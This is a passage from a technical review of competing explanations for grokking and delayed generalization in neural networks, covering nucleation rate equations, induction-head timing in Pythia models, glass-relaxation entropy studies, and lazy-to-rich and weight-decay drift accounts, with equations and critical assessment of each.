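Dong then added artificial noise, equally strong in every direction, to all the weights. The noise never helped with a circuit labelled as having two parts. With one labelled as having three, noise at a temperature of about 0.003 shortened the wait by 23–41%, while stronger noise lengthened it again. This would be expected if noise helps a network over a barrier but also damages the circuits it forms. If these runs used the summing task, however, the three-part label is unreliable. In Pythia models, noise at a temperature of 0.001 destroyed a composite circuit but left one of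 its parts intact.

So a network can respond to thermal noise even if ordinary training doesn't supply any. However, Dong's fitted curve adds the artificial temperature to an intrinsic SGD noise level of about 0.0005, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SGD has no temperature.

### The data floor

Training has no native temperature, so the main control in the rate equation is the data. Dong continued training a 70-million-weight Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. These passages reward an induction circuit, which predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. None of 12 runs formed the circuit when repeated passages made up 26% of the data or less, but four of five did at 28%. At 20%, the circuit didn't form even when the batch size was increased eightfold, which showed the model eight times as many repeated passages.

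The claimed floor applies only to runs of a fixed length, and zero successes in 12 runs is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 24%. Dong expects circuits to form briefly and then dissolve in much longer runs below the floor, as they did in a small model.

The floor depends on competition from other things to learn. In small models, it appeared only when Dong diluted the task with 24 other skills, more than the network had attention heads. Diluting the task with random symbols, or with one easy skill that the network soon learned, produced no floor.

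Adding a competing pull to the product network shows why. With three parts missing,

$$\dot s = c\,s^2 - r\,s ,$$

where $c$ is the relevant share of the data and $r$ is the strength of the competition. This has the same form as the equation for the weak feature in Ersoy and Wiesner's network, where weight decay supplied the second term. The parts grow only if $s$ exceeds $r/c$. Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, nothing grows once $c$ falls below $r$, and that is the floor.

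Under this equation, the same circuit can form by either of the rival mechanisms, steady amplification or nucleation, depending on the data. Parts that start at 0.01 grow even without noise when the threshold $r/c$ is 0.005, but when $r/c$ is 0.02, they shrink unless a chance fluctuation carries them above the threshold.

Dong tested the site term $N$ by training on plain text before introducing the repeated passages. Once they were introduced, the wait for the circuit to form rose from 506 steps with no delay to about 1,110 after a 600-step delay. After a 3,600-step delay the circuit never formed, even though the validation loss kept improving. Resetting only the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability to learn the circuit in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what the heads pass on restored it in none of six. These results strongly support the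 idea that competing skills use up the available heads. When Dong varied sites, batch size and data share together, the rate equation's errors were 8.4% and 1.3% well above the floor, but 112% close to it.

### Forecasting induction

The rate equation also implies that a circuit appears at a fixed multiple of the training step at which its first part appears. For induction, the first part is a head that attends to the previous word, and the multiple was 1.241 in five Pythia models. Dong used this value, without refitting it, to predict when induction would appear in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. Five of those six were variants trained on deduplicated data. In OLMo-1B, a model from another family, the multiple was 1.244.

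The precision depends heavily on interpolation. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Judging by Dong's figures for a later skill, induction seems to appear at around step 800, so both events probably fall inside that gap. Other thresholds and ways of interpolating gave median errors between 4.4% and 13%. A forecast from a single measurement at step 512, before induction had appeared, had a median error of 12.8%, which is arguably more impressive.

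A 5% error is also hard to reconcile with random nucleation. If the wait for induction were memoryless, even a forecast with exactly the right mean would have a median error of 64%. If only the wait after the first part were memoryless, the median error would be 12%. The fitted barrier is also low, since $\beta\approx0.23$ means that each extra part lengthens the wait by only 26%. Induction in these models looks much closer to the near-deterministic end of Dong's range than to the memoryless end.

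Other work on timing points both ways. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size $B$ and context size $C$ (the length of text the model reads at once) predict the step at which induction heads appear:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

For a context of 1,024, this gives about 2,800 steps with a batch of 16 and 780 with a batch of 512. Model size made no significant difference, and results varied little across three seeds. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten seeds per model size on a task of continuing a repeated sequence and found, by contrast, that the ability appeared at widely varying steps and never appeared in some of the smaller models. The two findings are compatible, although Dong presents the forecasts as a counterexample to this randomness. The ability can appear at different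 steps in different seeds and still follow the first part closely within each run.

Dong's evidence comes from two families of language models with at most 1.4 billion weights, and several experiments have only two or three runs per condition.

### Heat, coincidence or amplification

Thermal escape, nucleation and amplification can all produce a plateau followed by a sudden rise. Thermal escape predicts that more minibatch noise shortens the plateau, and Dong's results count against that. One could distinguish nucleation from amplification by repeating Barak and colleagues' test on Dong's hardest tasks, starting many runs from identical weights and changing only the order of the data. Waiting times would still vary widely between runs if nucleation is the cause, but would be similar if amplification is.

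Nucleation applies less directly to grokking. Baherwani and colleagues study abrupt learning, a sudden drop in training loss, which they distinguish from grokking. Dong's networks were likewise still failing on their training data during the plateau, so they had no memorizing state to leave. In Nanda and colleagues' grokking run, the steady progress during the plateau looks more like amplification than nucleation.

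## Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that a memorizing network resembles a glass and that grokking is its slow relaxation towards equilibrium. Thermal escape and nucleation both explain the delay before grokking as a wait for a single event. A glass changes slowly all the time, which is closer to the steady progress that Nanda and colleagues measured during the plateau.

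### What a glass is

The molecules of a liquid constantly rearrange themselves, which keeps the liquid in equilibrium as it cools. They rearrange more slowly as the temperature falls. If the liquid cools too fast for them to rearrange in time, it sets into a disordered solid called a glass. Faster cooling leaves the glass further from equilibrium. The glass then moves slowly towards a more stable arrangement, a process physicists call relaxation.

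Supercooled water has settled as a liquid and stays liquid until a crystal forms, whereas a glass has not settled, so its behaviour depends on its history. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) describes a standard test for this, in which researchers cool a system suddenly, wait for a while, then measure how long it takes to move a given distance. The length of the wait makes no difference in equilibrium, but a glass moves more slowly after a longer wait, an effect called aging.

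This slowness doesn't require barriers, so a long delay without one is physically reasonable. In one of the most studied models of glasses, the system slows down because more and more directions become nearly flat.

Zhang and colleagues match the parts as follows.

| Glass | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Positions of the molecules | Weights |
| Energy | Training loss |
| Hot liquid | Network with random starting weights |
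| Rapid cooling | Optimizer quickly lowering the training loss |
| Glass | Memorizing state |
| Slow relaxation | Plateau before generalization |
| Equilibrium at low energy | Generalizing state |

In their account, the network moves slowly on the plateau because gradients are small once the training loss is low.

### Wang–Landau sampling

To find out which states equilibrium favours, they measured the entropy

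$$S(L, A) = \ln V(L, A),$$

where $V(L,A)$ is the volume of weight settings with training loss $L$ and test accuracy $A$. The total volume is infinite, so they confined the weights to a range covering the values that normal training reaches.

Random sampling would almost never find a network that fits the training data. Wang–Landau sampling solves this by pushing the system away from places it has already visited. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, give the steps for a network whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$, with training accuracy in place of training loss:

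1. Divide the possible values of training and test accuracy into bins, and give every bin the same entropy estimate.
2. Flip a few weights at random and find the new bin.
3. Accept the move with probability $\min(1,\, e^{S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}}})$, using the current estimates.
4. Add a small amount to the estimate for the bin where the network now is.
5. When the visits are spread evenly over all bins, make the added amount smaller and continue.

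Suppose there are two bins with volumes 1 and 1,000. At first the network spends nearly all its time in the larger one, so that bin's entropy estimate rises and moves into it become less likely. Once its estimate is higher by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, which is the true difference in entropy, the network visits both bins equally often and the difference between the estimates stops growing.

For continuous weights, Zhang and colleagues treat each weight as a particle and apply a force:

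$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{\partial S}{\partial \ln L}\,\nabla \ln L \;-\; \frac{\partial S}{\partial A}\,\nabla A .$$

Friction and random kicks hold the particles at a constant temperature. The force points towards lower estimated entropy, and so towards bins the network has visited less. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smoothed version instead.

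### The entropy of three arithmetic tasks

The experiments used Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer with a smaller modulus, 67, and trained it on half of the 4,489 input pairs. The three tasks were $x+y$, $x^2+y$ and $x^3+xy^2+y$. With AdamW, the network grokked the first two, with a longer delay on the second, and never learned the third. Mapping the entropy of the first task alone took 60 million sampling steps and about 6,000 GPU hours.

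On a plot of test accuracy against training loss, the first two runs trace an L. The loss falls while test accuracy stays low, and then accuracy rises while the loss stays low. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along this second stretch, and found that the test accuracy with the greatest entropy changes continuously as the loss falls. They conclude that grokking requires no barrier crossing and is not a first-order transition.

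At low training loss, networks that generalize occupied the most volume and lay far above the AdamW run on the plot. This gap is called the high-entropy advantage. In the unlearnable task, networks that fail on test data occupied the most volume, so high entropy alone does not produce generalization.

The idea comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, found that the highest-entropy networks matched or beat trained ones on four kinds of task, including house prices and handwritten digits. In one test, the advantage shrank as networks got wider and had disappeared at a width of 1,000.

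Pakman and colleagues found the opposite ranking in networks with two-valued weights. In all 18 combinations of network, image dataset and training-set size, gradient training beat the typical network that fits the data. For their basic network and a training set of 30 digit images, the typical solution scored 28.5% on test data, while full-batch training scored 58.7%. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The typical solution therefore generalizes well only if the data constrain it enough, and its large advantage in modular arithmetic may be special to such tasks.

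### Whether two coordinates can rule out a barrier

The entropy plot counts all the weight settings with a given loss and accuracy, whether or not they are connected. Many networks could have 50% test accuracy, yet a particular memorizing network might be unable to reach any of them without first raising its loss.

The plot also leaves out weight decay, because its loss is the cross-entropy on the training data alone. It would therefore not show a barrier like the one in Ersoy and Wiesner's network, which comes entirely from the regularization penalty.

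The argument from continuity is weaker still. As water at 0 °C loses heat, the share of ice rises gradually from 0 to 100%, so freezing is continuous as a function of energy even though it is abrupt as a function of temperature. Training loss corresponds to energy here, so a continuous curve is compatible with a first-order transition, particularly one with a mixed phase like Rubin and colleagues'. A better test would use the slope of entropy against loss, which is $1/T$ in equilibrium. In an ordinary first-order transition, that slope stops falling over a range of losses.

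The two groups also asked different questions. Rubin and colleagues varied noise, data and width and described networks after they had settled, while Zhang and colleagues followed one training run per task over time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different networks and data probably explain the disagreement. This is more modest than their claim to have overturned the earlier result.

They have a strong reply on the barrier. Their AdamW runs were full-batch, so minibatch noise could not have carried the network over one, yet it still generalized. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, a follow-up from the same group, adds that the training loss falls throughout the transition. The network therefore found at least one path through the full weight space without a substantial barrier. This is better evidence than the entropy plot, although it covers only the memorizing states that these runs visited.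 The follow-up also narrows the claim to the absence of "macroscopic" barriers, so small ones may still exist.

### What moves the network

The full-batch runs are a problem for the rest of the analogy, because heat drives the relaxation of a real glass and full-batch training has a temperature of zero. Nothing pushes the weights towards a region merely because it is large. The weights could still relax slowly, but something other than entropy must drive the relaxation.

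Weight decay is the obvious candidate, but it opposes entropy in one respect, because it moves the network into a much smaller part of weight space. In a network with 200,000 weights, shrinking every weight by 1% reduces the available volume by a factor of about $e^{2000}$. However, generalizing solutions may make up a larger share of that smaller part.

Zhang and colleagues tested the analogy by removing grokking. After every AdamW step, they rescaled the weights to an overall length, or norm, of 30. At three network widths, the delay largely disappeared and the runs stayed just below the maximum-entropy curve. They interpret this as the behavior of a liquid that cools slowly enough to avoid becoming a glass. But fixing the norm changes the landscape as well as the route training takes through it. At that norm, their sampler could not reach strongly memorizing states, so almost any account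 would predict a shorter plateau.

A direct test would slow the cooling without changing the landscape. Reducing the learning rate doesn't do this in full-batch gradient descent, because with small steps the network follows nearly the same path, but more slowly.

Their second test used an optimizer called WanD, which applies Wang–Landau sampling to the training loss alone. On modular addition, it generalized in about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as AdamW, but with almost no gap between training and test accuracy. The norm rose throughout and reached about 175. Generalization therefore doesn't require a small norm, which is evidence against theories that attribute grokking solely to the norm reaching a suitable range. Falling norms could still play a part in AdamW runs.

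WanD also supplies the thermal noise that those AdamW runs lacked, so its success shows what a heated network can do. Combining WanD with AdamW led to generalization almost three times as fast as with AdamW alone on $x^2+y$. However, the combination used test accuracy to set the balance between the two optimizers, information that an ordinary training method would not have.

### Looking for glassy motion

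In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) looked for the typical features of a glass in image classifiers trained with Langevin noise. In a glass, neighbours temporarily trap each molecule (caging), and relaxation times grow without limit as it cools. They found no caging, and relaxation times did not grow without limit at any temperature above zero. Aging did appear at low temperatures in small networks, with or without regularization, but not in large unregularized networks that could fit all their data. Grokking networks are usually both large and regularized, a combination that their measurements of motion did not include.

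Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw aging in large networks trained by SGD, but only while the training loss was falling. Once the loss approached zero, the aging stopped and the weights wandered near the bottom of the loss landscape. In a grokking run, the plateau begins at about that point.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* measures how the weights move during grokking on $x^2+y$ modulo 67. The distance they moved in 20 steps fell from about 1 to 0.01 in the first 100 steps and to about 0.0001 by step 10,000. Chan and colleagues also copied networks at different points in training and gave each copy different, very small random kicks. Copies made at the start drifted apart, remained about equally similar during the plateau, and separated further around the time of generalization. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 steps remained almost identical for a long time.

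They read the slowing and the dependence on age as signs of a glass. But they found that the weights moved in nearly straight lines after memorization, and deterministic drift would also produce a slow, straight path that small kicks barely alter. The network generalized around step 3,000 even though its movement continued to slow, so it did not need to regain mobility to generalize.

The intervention is based on a method physicists use to speed up simulations of glasses by swapping particles. Whenever a layer's path became too straight, they swapped the values of randomly chosen pairs of weights within that layer. Networks trained this way generalized at about 650 steps, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. This is surprising because one might expect the swaps to destroy whatever the network had learned.

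The link to glass physics is looser than the name suggests. The physicists' method accepts swaps according to a rule that preserves the equilibrium distribution, so it reaches the same equilibrium sooner. Chan and colleagues accepted any swap that did not raise the training loss above its initial value, which does not guarantee this. Large Gaussian noise produced a similar speed-up. Whether or not the network is a glass, the experiment shows that disturbing a memorizing network can help it generalize.

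### Whether a grokked network is in equilibrium

If grokking is relaxation to equilibrium, a network that has finished grokking should resemble a typical high-entropy one. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that each had a norm of 30 and perfect test accuracy on addition modulo 67. One came from Wang–Landau sampling and the other from AdamW. They then trained both to memorize 500 additional examples while continuing to train on the original ones.

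| Additional examples | AdamW network's accuracy on the original test | High-entropy network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 75% | about 95% |
| $x^2+y$ modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| $x+y$ modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

The networks differed even more internally. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a weight matrix makes substantial use of, up to 128 here. For the matrix that forms attention queries, it was 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the high-entropy one. *The Grokked Illusion* attributes the better memory to richer features. But much of the extra rank may come from random weights, since a matrix of that size filled with independent Gaussian numbers has an effective rank of about 103. That would fit the entropy picture, in which typical solutions leave most weights free to vary.

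The experiment used only one starting network of each kind. The ten random seeds repeated only the later training, so they don't measure how much AdamW networks differ from each other. Still, the result is a problem for the glass account, in which fixed-norm AdamW runs were supposed to stay close to equilibrium. They did on the plot of loss and accuracy, but this network was far from equilibrium in weight space. Matching an equilibrium network's loss and accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has relaxed to equilibrium.

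### A random walk towards wide valleys

In Kozyrev's *How to explain grokking*, the network also moves towards greater entropy, but noise is essential. During memorization, the gradient moves the weights in a consistent direction, so the distance they travel grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$. Once the training loss is zero, the weights move by random walk among the zero-loss solutions, and distance grows only as $\sqrt{t}$. If the two distances are equal, the delay is the square of the memorization time. This matches Power and colleagues' main run, which took about $10^3$ steps to memorize and $10^6$ to generalize.

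The match depends on an unstated assumption about step sizes. Let $g$ be the typical gradient length during memorization and $\mathrm{Tr}\,C$ the total variance of the single-example gradients. Each directed step has length $\eta g$ and each random step about $\eta\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,C/B}$. Setting the distances equal gives

$$t_{\text{delay}} = \frac{B\,g^2}{\mathrm{Tr}\,C}\;t_{\text{memorize}}^2 .$$

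The delay equals the square of the memorization time only if the factor in front is 1. In the run on addition modulo 17, the network memorized the training data at about step 400. A factor of 1 would give a delay of 160,000 steps, but the observed delay was about 10,100.

The fuller formula can be tested against thermal escape by varying the batch size while holding the learning rate and $C$ fixed. Quadrupling the batch size should quadruple the delay under the formula, whereas under thermal escape the delay should grow exponentially with batch size. But $C$ is a problem for Kozyrev's account, which needs the walk to begin where the network fits every example perfectly. Minibatch noise vanishes there, so the walk would stop unless there were another source of noise.

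He also explains why smaller training sets lengthen the delay. If each example rules out a fixed share of the zero-loss solutions, the volume to search falls exponentially as examples are added, and the search time falls with it. Power and colleagues observed a roughly exponential dependence on the amount of data. Kozyrev uses a chemical rate formula for this argument, with a "barrier of entropy" in which the walk must find a small transition region from a much larger starting region. Zhang and colleagues found no such narrowing, at least in their two coordinates. Since a random walk needs noise, neither version of Kozyrev's account can explain grokking under full-batch gradient descent.

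## Slow deterministic drift from fixed features to learned ones

The lazy-to-rich account applies to the full-batch runs that Kozyrev's random walk cannot explain. In this account, the delay arises because the network quickly fits the training data with its initial features, but those features change much more slowly.

### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f(w,x)$ be a network's output for input $x$ and weights $w$. Near the starting weights $w_0$,

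$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Training is lazy for as long as this approximation holds. The output can still be a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the weights, and the gradients $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ act as fixed features. When the network trains on $x'$, its answer to $x$ changes in proportion to the overlap of the two gradients, which is called the neural tangent kernel:

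$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x').$$

If a lazy network starts with an output of zero and minimizes squared error, it ends up predicting $\sum_\mu c_\mu K(x,x_\mu)$, a sum over the training inputs $x_\mu$ with coefficients $c_\mu$ that fit the training answers exactly. It therefore generalizes well only if inputs that are similar under the initial kernel $K$ also have similar answers. In rich training, the gradients change, so the kernel does too.

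A network with one hidden neuron shows what decides between the two. Let

$$f = A\,(ab-1)\,x ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the two layers, both starting at 1, and $A$ is a fixed output scale. Subtracting 1 makes the initial output zero. The only training example is $x=1$ with the answer 1. The kernel is $A^2(a^2+b^2)$, and by symmetry the two weights stay equal, so the network fits the example when $a^2 = 1 + 1/A$.

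| Output scale | Each weight after fitting | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.01 times |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 11 times |

At a large output scale $A$, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change, whereas at a small scale the weights must move a long way. To compare scales fairly, experimenters divide the learning rate by $A^2$ so that all the networks start fitting at the same speed.

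### A quadratic target without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a delay in a network simple enough to analyse, trained by plain gradient descent with no regularization. The input has $D$ random Gaussian components, and the correct answer depends on a single direction $\beta$:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta\cdot x)^2, \qquad f = \frac{A}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[w_i\cdot x + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i\cdot x)^2\Big].$$

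With random starting weights, the kernel is proportional to $x\cdot x' + \epsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2$. Its eigenvalues, which set how readily a lazy network learns each kind of function, are $1/D$ for linear functions and $2\epsilon^2/D^2$ for most quadratic ones. (The paper's main text has $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$, but the derivation in its appendix gives the square.) With $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the linear eigenvalue is 200 times the quadratic one, although the target has no linear part. A lazy network would need roughly 20,000 examples to generalize. If the network turns its weights towards $\beta$, the number of examples it needs is proportional to $D$ rather than $D^2$.

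The network began by fitting the data with a linear function. The training loss fell while the test loss rose. At around 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to align with $\beta$, the linear parts of the different neurons cancelled, and the test loss fell.

Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for such a delay: the network must start lazy, its initial kernel must suit the task badly, and the amount of data must be intermediate. They varied all three. With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 its training and test losses fell together. To vary the fit between kernel and task, they replaced the correct answers with eigenvectors of the initial kernel. The network generalized at once on the top eigenvector, late on the 70th and never on the 100th. Lowering $\epsilon$ also lengthened the delay but improved the final test loss, because a network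 with worse initial features had to learn better ones.

The output scale $A$ had the clearest effect. Raising it lengthened the delay continuously, and lowering it removed the delay. The same approach worked in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, where the delay had almost disappeared at $A = 0.15$. In that model, at $A = 0.5$, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising $A$ to 1.4 brought it back.

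The transformer provides weaker evidence for the lazy start itself. Its loss soon diverged from that of the linear approximation, yet it still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient but not necessary for late feature learning.

### Weight decay as a clock

In Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, the remaining training error has to drive the change of features. Weight decay can drive this change even after the network has fitted the data, and it also lets us derive a formula for the delay.

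Suppose that multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, where $L$ is typically the number of layers. Start training from $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed weight vector with zero output and $\alpha$ is large. The network needs only a slight change of direction to fit the data. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks all the weights at the rate $\lambda$, so

$$\theta(t) = \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,(\bar\theta + \delta), \qquad f \approx (\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L\;\nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\delta .$$

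The output must stay near the correct answers, which are of order 1, so the change of direction $\delta$ has to grow as the prefactor shrinks:

$$|\delta| \sim (\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^{-L}.$$

With two layers and $\alpha = 10$, $|\delta|$ is about 0.01 at the start. The network stays lazy while $|\delta|$ is small and leaves the lazy regime when $|\delta|$ reaches 1. That happens when $\alpha e^{-\lambda t} = 1$, or

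$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\alpha, \qquad k = \frac{\ln\alpha}{\eta\lambda}\ \text{steps}.$$

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into a theorem in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. For any small fraction $c$, as $\alpha$ grows and $\lambda$ shrinks as a power of $\alpha$, the network still gives the lazy solution at time $(1-c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$. At some time between $\ln\alpha/\lambda$ and $(1+c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$, it comes close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of fitting the data with the smallest weights. For classification, the corresponding problem is to separate the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights.

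The transition is therefore sharp relative to the delay. It takes a time of order $1/\lambda$, and the delay is only $\ln\alpha$ times as long. For $\alpha=10$ that factor is 2.3, so the theorem explains little of the abruptness seen at realistic scales.

Their experiment on a multiplication table tests the formula in steps. The table has 97 rows and 97 columns, and the network sees 5% of the entries. The lazy solution fits these and puts zero everywhere else. The solution with the smallest weights favours matrices of low rank, and a multiplication table has rank 1. With $\alpha=10$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the formula gives

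$$k = \frac{2.30}{0.1\times 0.0001} \approx 230{,}000 .$$

Gradient descent fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million steps. The predicted time is about a quarter of the observed time, which is reasonable for a formula that ignores constants.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with full-batch gradient descent. It fitted the training data within a million steps and generalized after roughly ten million. Its starting weights were the standard size, so the formula gives only the time unit $1/(\eta\lambda)$, which is 5 million steps. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay lengthened the delay. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually.

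The drift is towards small weights, and whether that helps depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues built a classification problem that suits the lazy solution, with 32 training examples. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but with further training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. This result is good evidence for the mechanism, because a theory in which training always moves towards better generalization would not predict it.

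### Sliding along the set of solutions

Large starting weights are not essential. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result for any smooth loss whose minima, near where training arrives, form a smooth surface. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, training separates into two phases. The weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay and land on the surface. Then, over times of order $1/\lambda$, they slide along it. The loss gradient opposes any step off the surface and vanishes on it, so only weight decay can move them:

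$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = -P(w)\,w, \qquad \tau = \lambda t ,$$

where $P(w)$ keeps only the part of the pull that lies along the surface. The weights take the direction that shortens them fastest without giving up the fit.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, that has to learn addition from the single example $1+1=2$, starting from $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=1$. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits the example, but only $(1,1)$ adds correctly in general. Under gradient descent, the sum $w_1+w_2$ and the difference $w_2-w_1$ evolve separately. With half the squared error as the loss, learning rate $\eta=0.1$ and weight decay $\lambda=0.01$, the error in the sum shrinks by about 20% per step, while the difference shrinks by only 0.1%.

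| Step | Weights | Squared error on the example | Average squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | (0.00, 1.96) | 0.001 | 1.92 |
| 700 | (0.50, 1.49) | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| 2,300 | (0.89, 1.10) | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The test inputs are standard Gaussian numbers. The model fits its training example within 20 steps but needs about 2,300 steps to generalize. Halving $\lambda$ would roughly double the time to generalize. The test error declines smoothly throughout and looks like a sudden drop only on a logarithmic time axis.

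This model is linear in its weights, so its training is lazy throughout and it learns no features, yet it still generalizes late. Drift towards small weights and the change from lazy to rich training are therefore distinct mechanisms, though they happen together in the multiplication-table experiment.

In their own experiment, which has features to learn, Boursier and colleagues trained a network to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, with $\lambda=0.001$ and a step size of 0.01. The network fitted the visible entries after about 100 steps. At about 10,000 steps, all but three of the singular values (the strengths of the independent components) began to shrink towards zero. By about a million steps, the network had recovered the true matrix.

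Musat tested the direction of the drift in small two-layer networks trained on modular addition by comparing each update with the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest within the solution set. The two directions agreed best while the networks were generalizing. This supports the theory during the most important period, but the theory describes the earlier part of the plateau less well.

The theorem does not cover most standard grokking experiments. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a network that classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss by enlarging its weights, so without weight decay, no finite weights minimize the loss. Boursier and colleagues leave this case open.

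They also write that, to their knowledge, regression cannot grok without weight decay, which seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues' result on a polynomial task. The two accounts differ mostly in what they count as fitting the data. When the squared error is exactly zero, the gradient is zero too, so without weight decay the weights never change again. Kumar and colleagues' network had fitted its training data only imperfectly, so a small gradient remained. Their definition of grokking requires only that the training loss fall much earlier than the test loss, not that the network first fit the training data completely.

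### Plateaus at a saddle

Drift can also be slow because training passes close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but at least one direction leads downhill. If $\varepsilon$ is the distance travelled in that direction and $\mu$ the rate at which it grows, then

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0\,e^{\mu t}, \qquad t_{\text{escape}} \approx \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ starts at $\varepsilon_0 = 0.0001$ and grows by 0.1% per step, it takes about 9,200 steps to reach 1 and stays below 0.1 for the first 6,900. The loss would show a long plateau and a late drop. Noise can supply the initial displacement, but the network has no barrier to climb. Making $\varepsilon_0$ ten times smaller adds only 2,300 steps.

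*Feature Lottery?* applies this picture to Nanda and colleagues' transformer and divides grokking into a crossing, a plateau and an escape. The crossing comes from a probe that sorts the network's internal activations $z$ into clusters without influencing training. The probe starts with all its cluster centres in one place. That arrangement becomes unstable when the probe's precision $\beta$ exceeds

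$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in their most variable direction. For addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1, the crossing came at about step 37, before the network had even fitted its training data at about step 250. The plateau lasted until about step 8,900. Then the activations for each answer drew together within a few hundred steps, and test accuracy jumped.

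The instability at step 37 is a property of the probe and does not show that the transformer is at a saddle of its own loss. The crossing occurred at the same step in runs without weight decay, which did not grok. It may mark a point after which generalization is possible, but it cannot be used to predict when the model will generalize.

Across six weight decays $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1, the escape time was proportional to $\lambda^{-1.23}$. This power law fitted much better than an exponential law for a barrier that weight decay lowers steadily. Training was also full-batch, so minibatch noise played no part. The claim that the network never escapes without weight decay is less secure, because those runs stopped after 50,000 steps, about a third of the time escape took at a weight decay of 0.1.

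Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, locate a saddle in the loss and calculate when it has an escape direction that helps the network learn. In their main example, a single neuron is trained to recover a hidden direction $\theta_*$ in $d$ dimensions from $n$ examples of the form $y=(\theta_*\cdot x)^2$. Because $y$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, the gradient at first contains no information about the direction. They prove that when $d$ is large, the neuron's overlap with $\theta_*$ stays near zero for any fixed number of full-batch steps. During this time the neuron overfits somewhat and approaches a saddle.

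The next stage depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian has a distinct direction of negative curvature, partly aligned with $\theta_*$, when $n/d$ is above a threshold, and no such direction below it. The calculated threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension, which matched the success rates of simulated neurons in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions. The proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The simulations support the hypothesis that the negative curvature then drives learning.

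In a run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value, and the neuron aligned with the useful direction later. The delay lengthens near the threshold, because the useful direction is then hardly more unstable than the useless ones. Unlike in grokking, the neuron never fitted its training data. Both losses ended at about 0.6, so there was no memorizing state.

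The threshold is a sharp transition in the amount of data, like those in the equilibrium accounts, but it comes from the curvature at the point gradient descent reaches. An efficient algorithm can find some trace of the direction with 0.5 examples per dimension, a twelfth of the threshold. Starting the neuron from that algorithm's estimate lowered its threshold about fivefold. So a sharp dependence on dataset size is not, on its own, evidence for an equilibrium transition.

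### Whether the norm explains the delay

The main objection to the weight-decay version is that networks can grok without their weights shrinking. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and it grokked while the norm of its weights rose. The norm also rose in their polynomial task. These cases, like the runs with the WanD optimizer, rule out any theory in which a network generalizes only once its weights have become small.

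Lyu and colleagues have a more basic reason to doubt that the norm itself matters. In the networks they study, scaling up all the weights makes every output larger but leaves the highest-scoring answer the same. Any classifier possible at one norm is therefore possible at every other.

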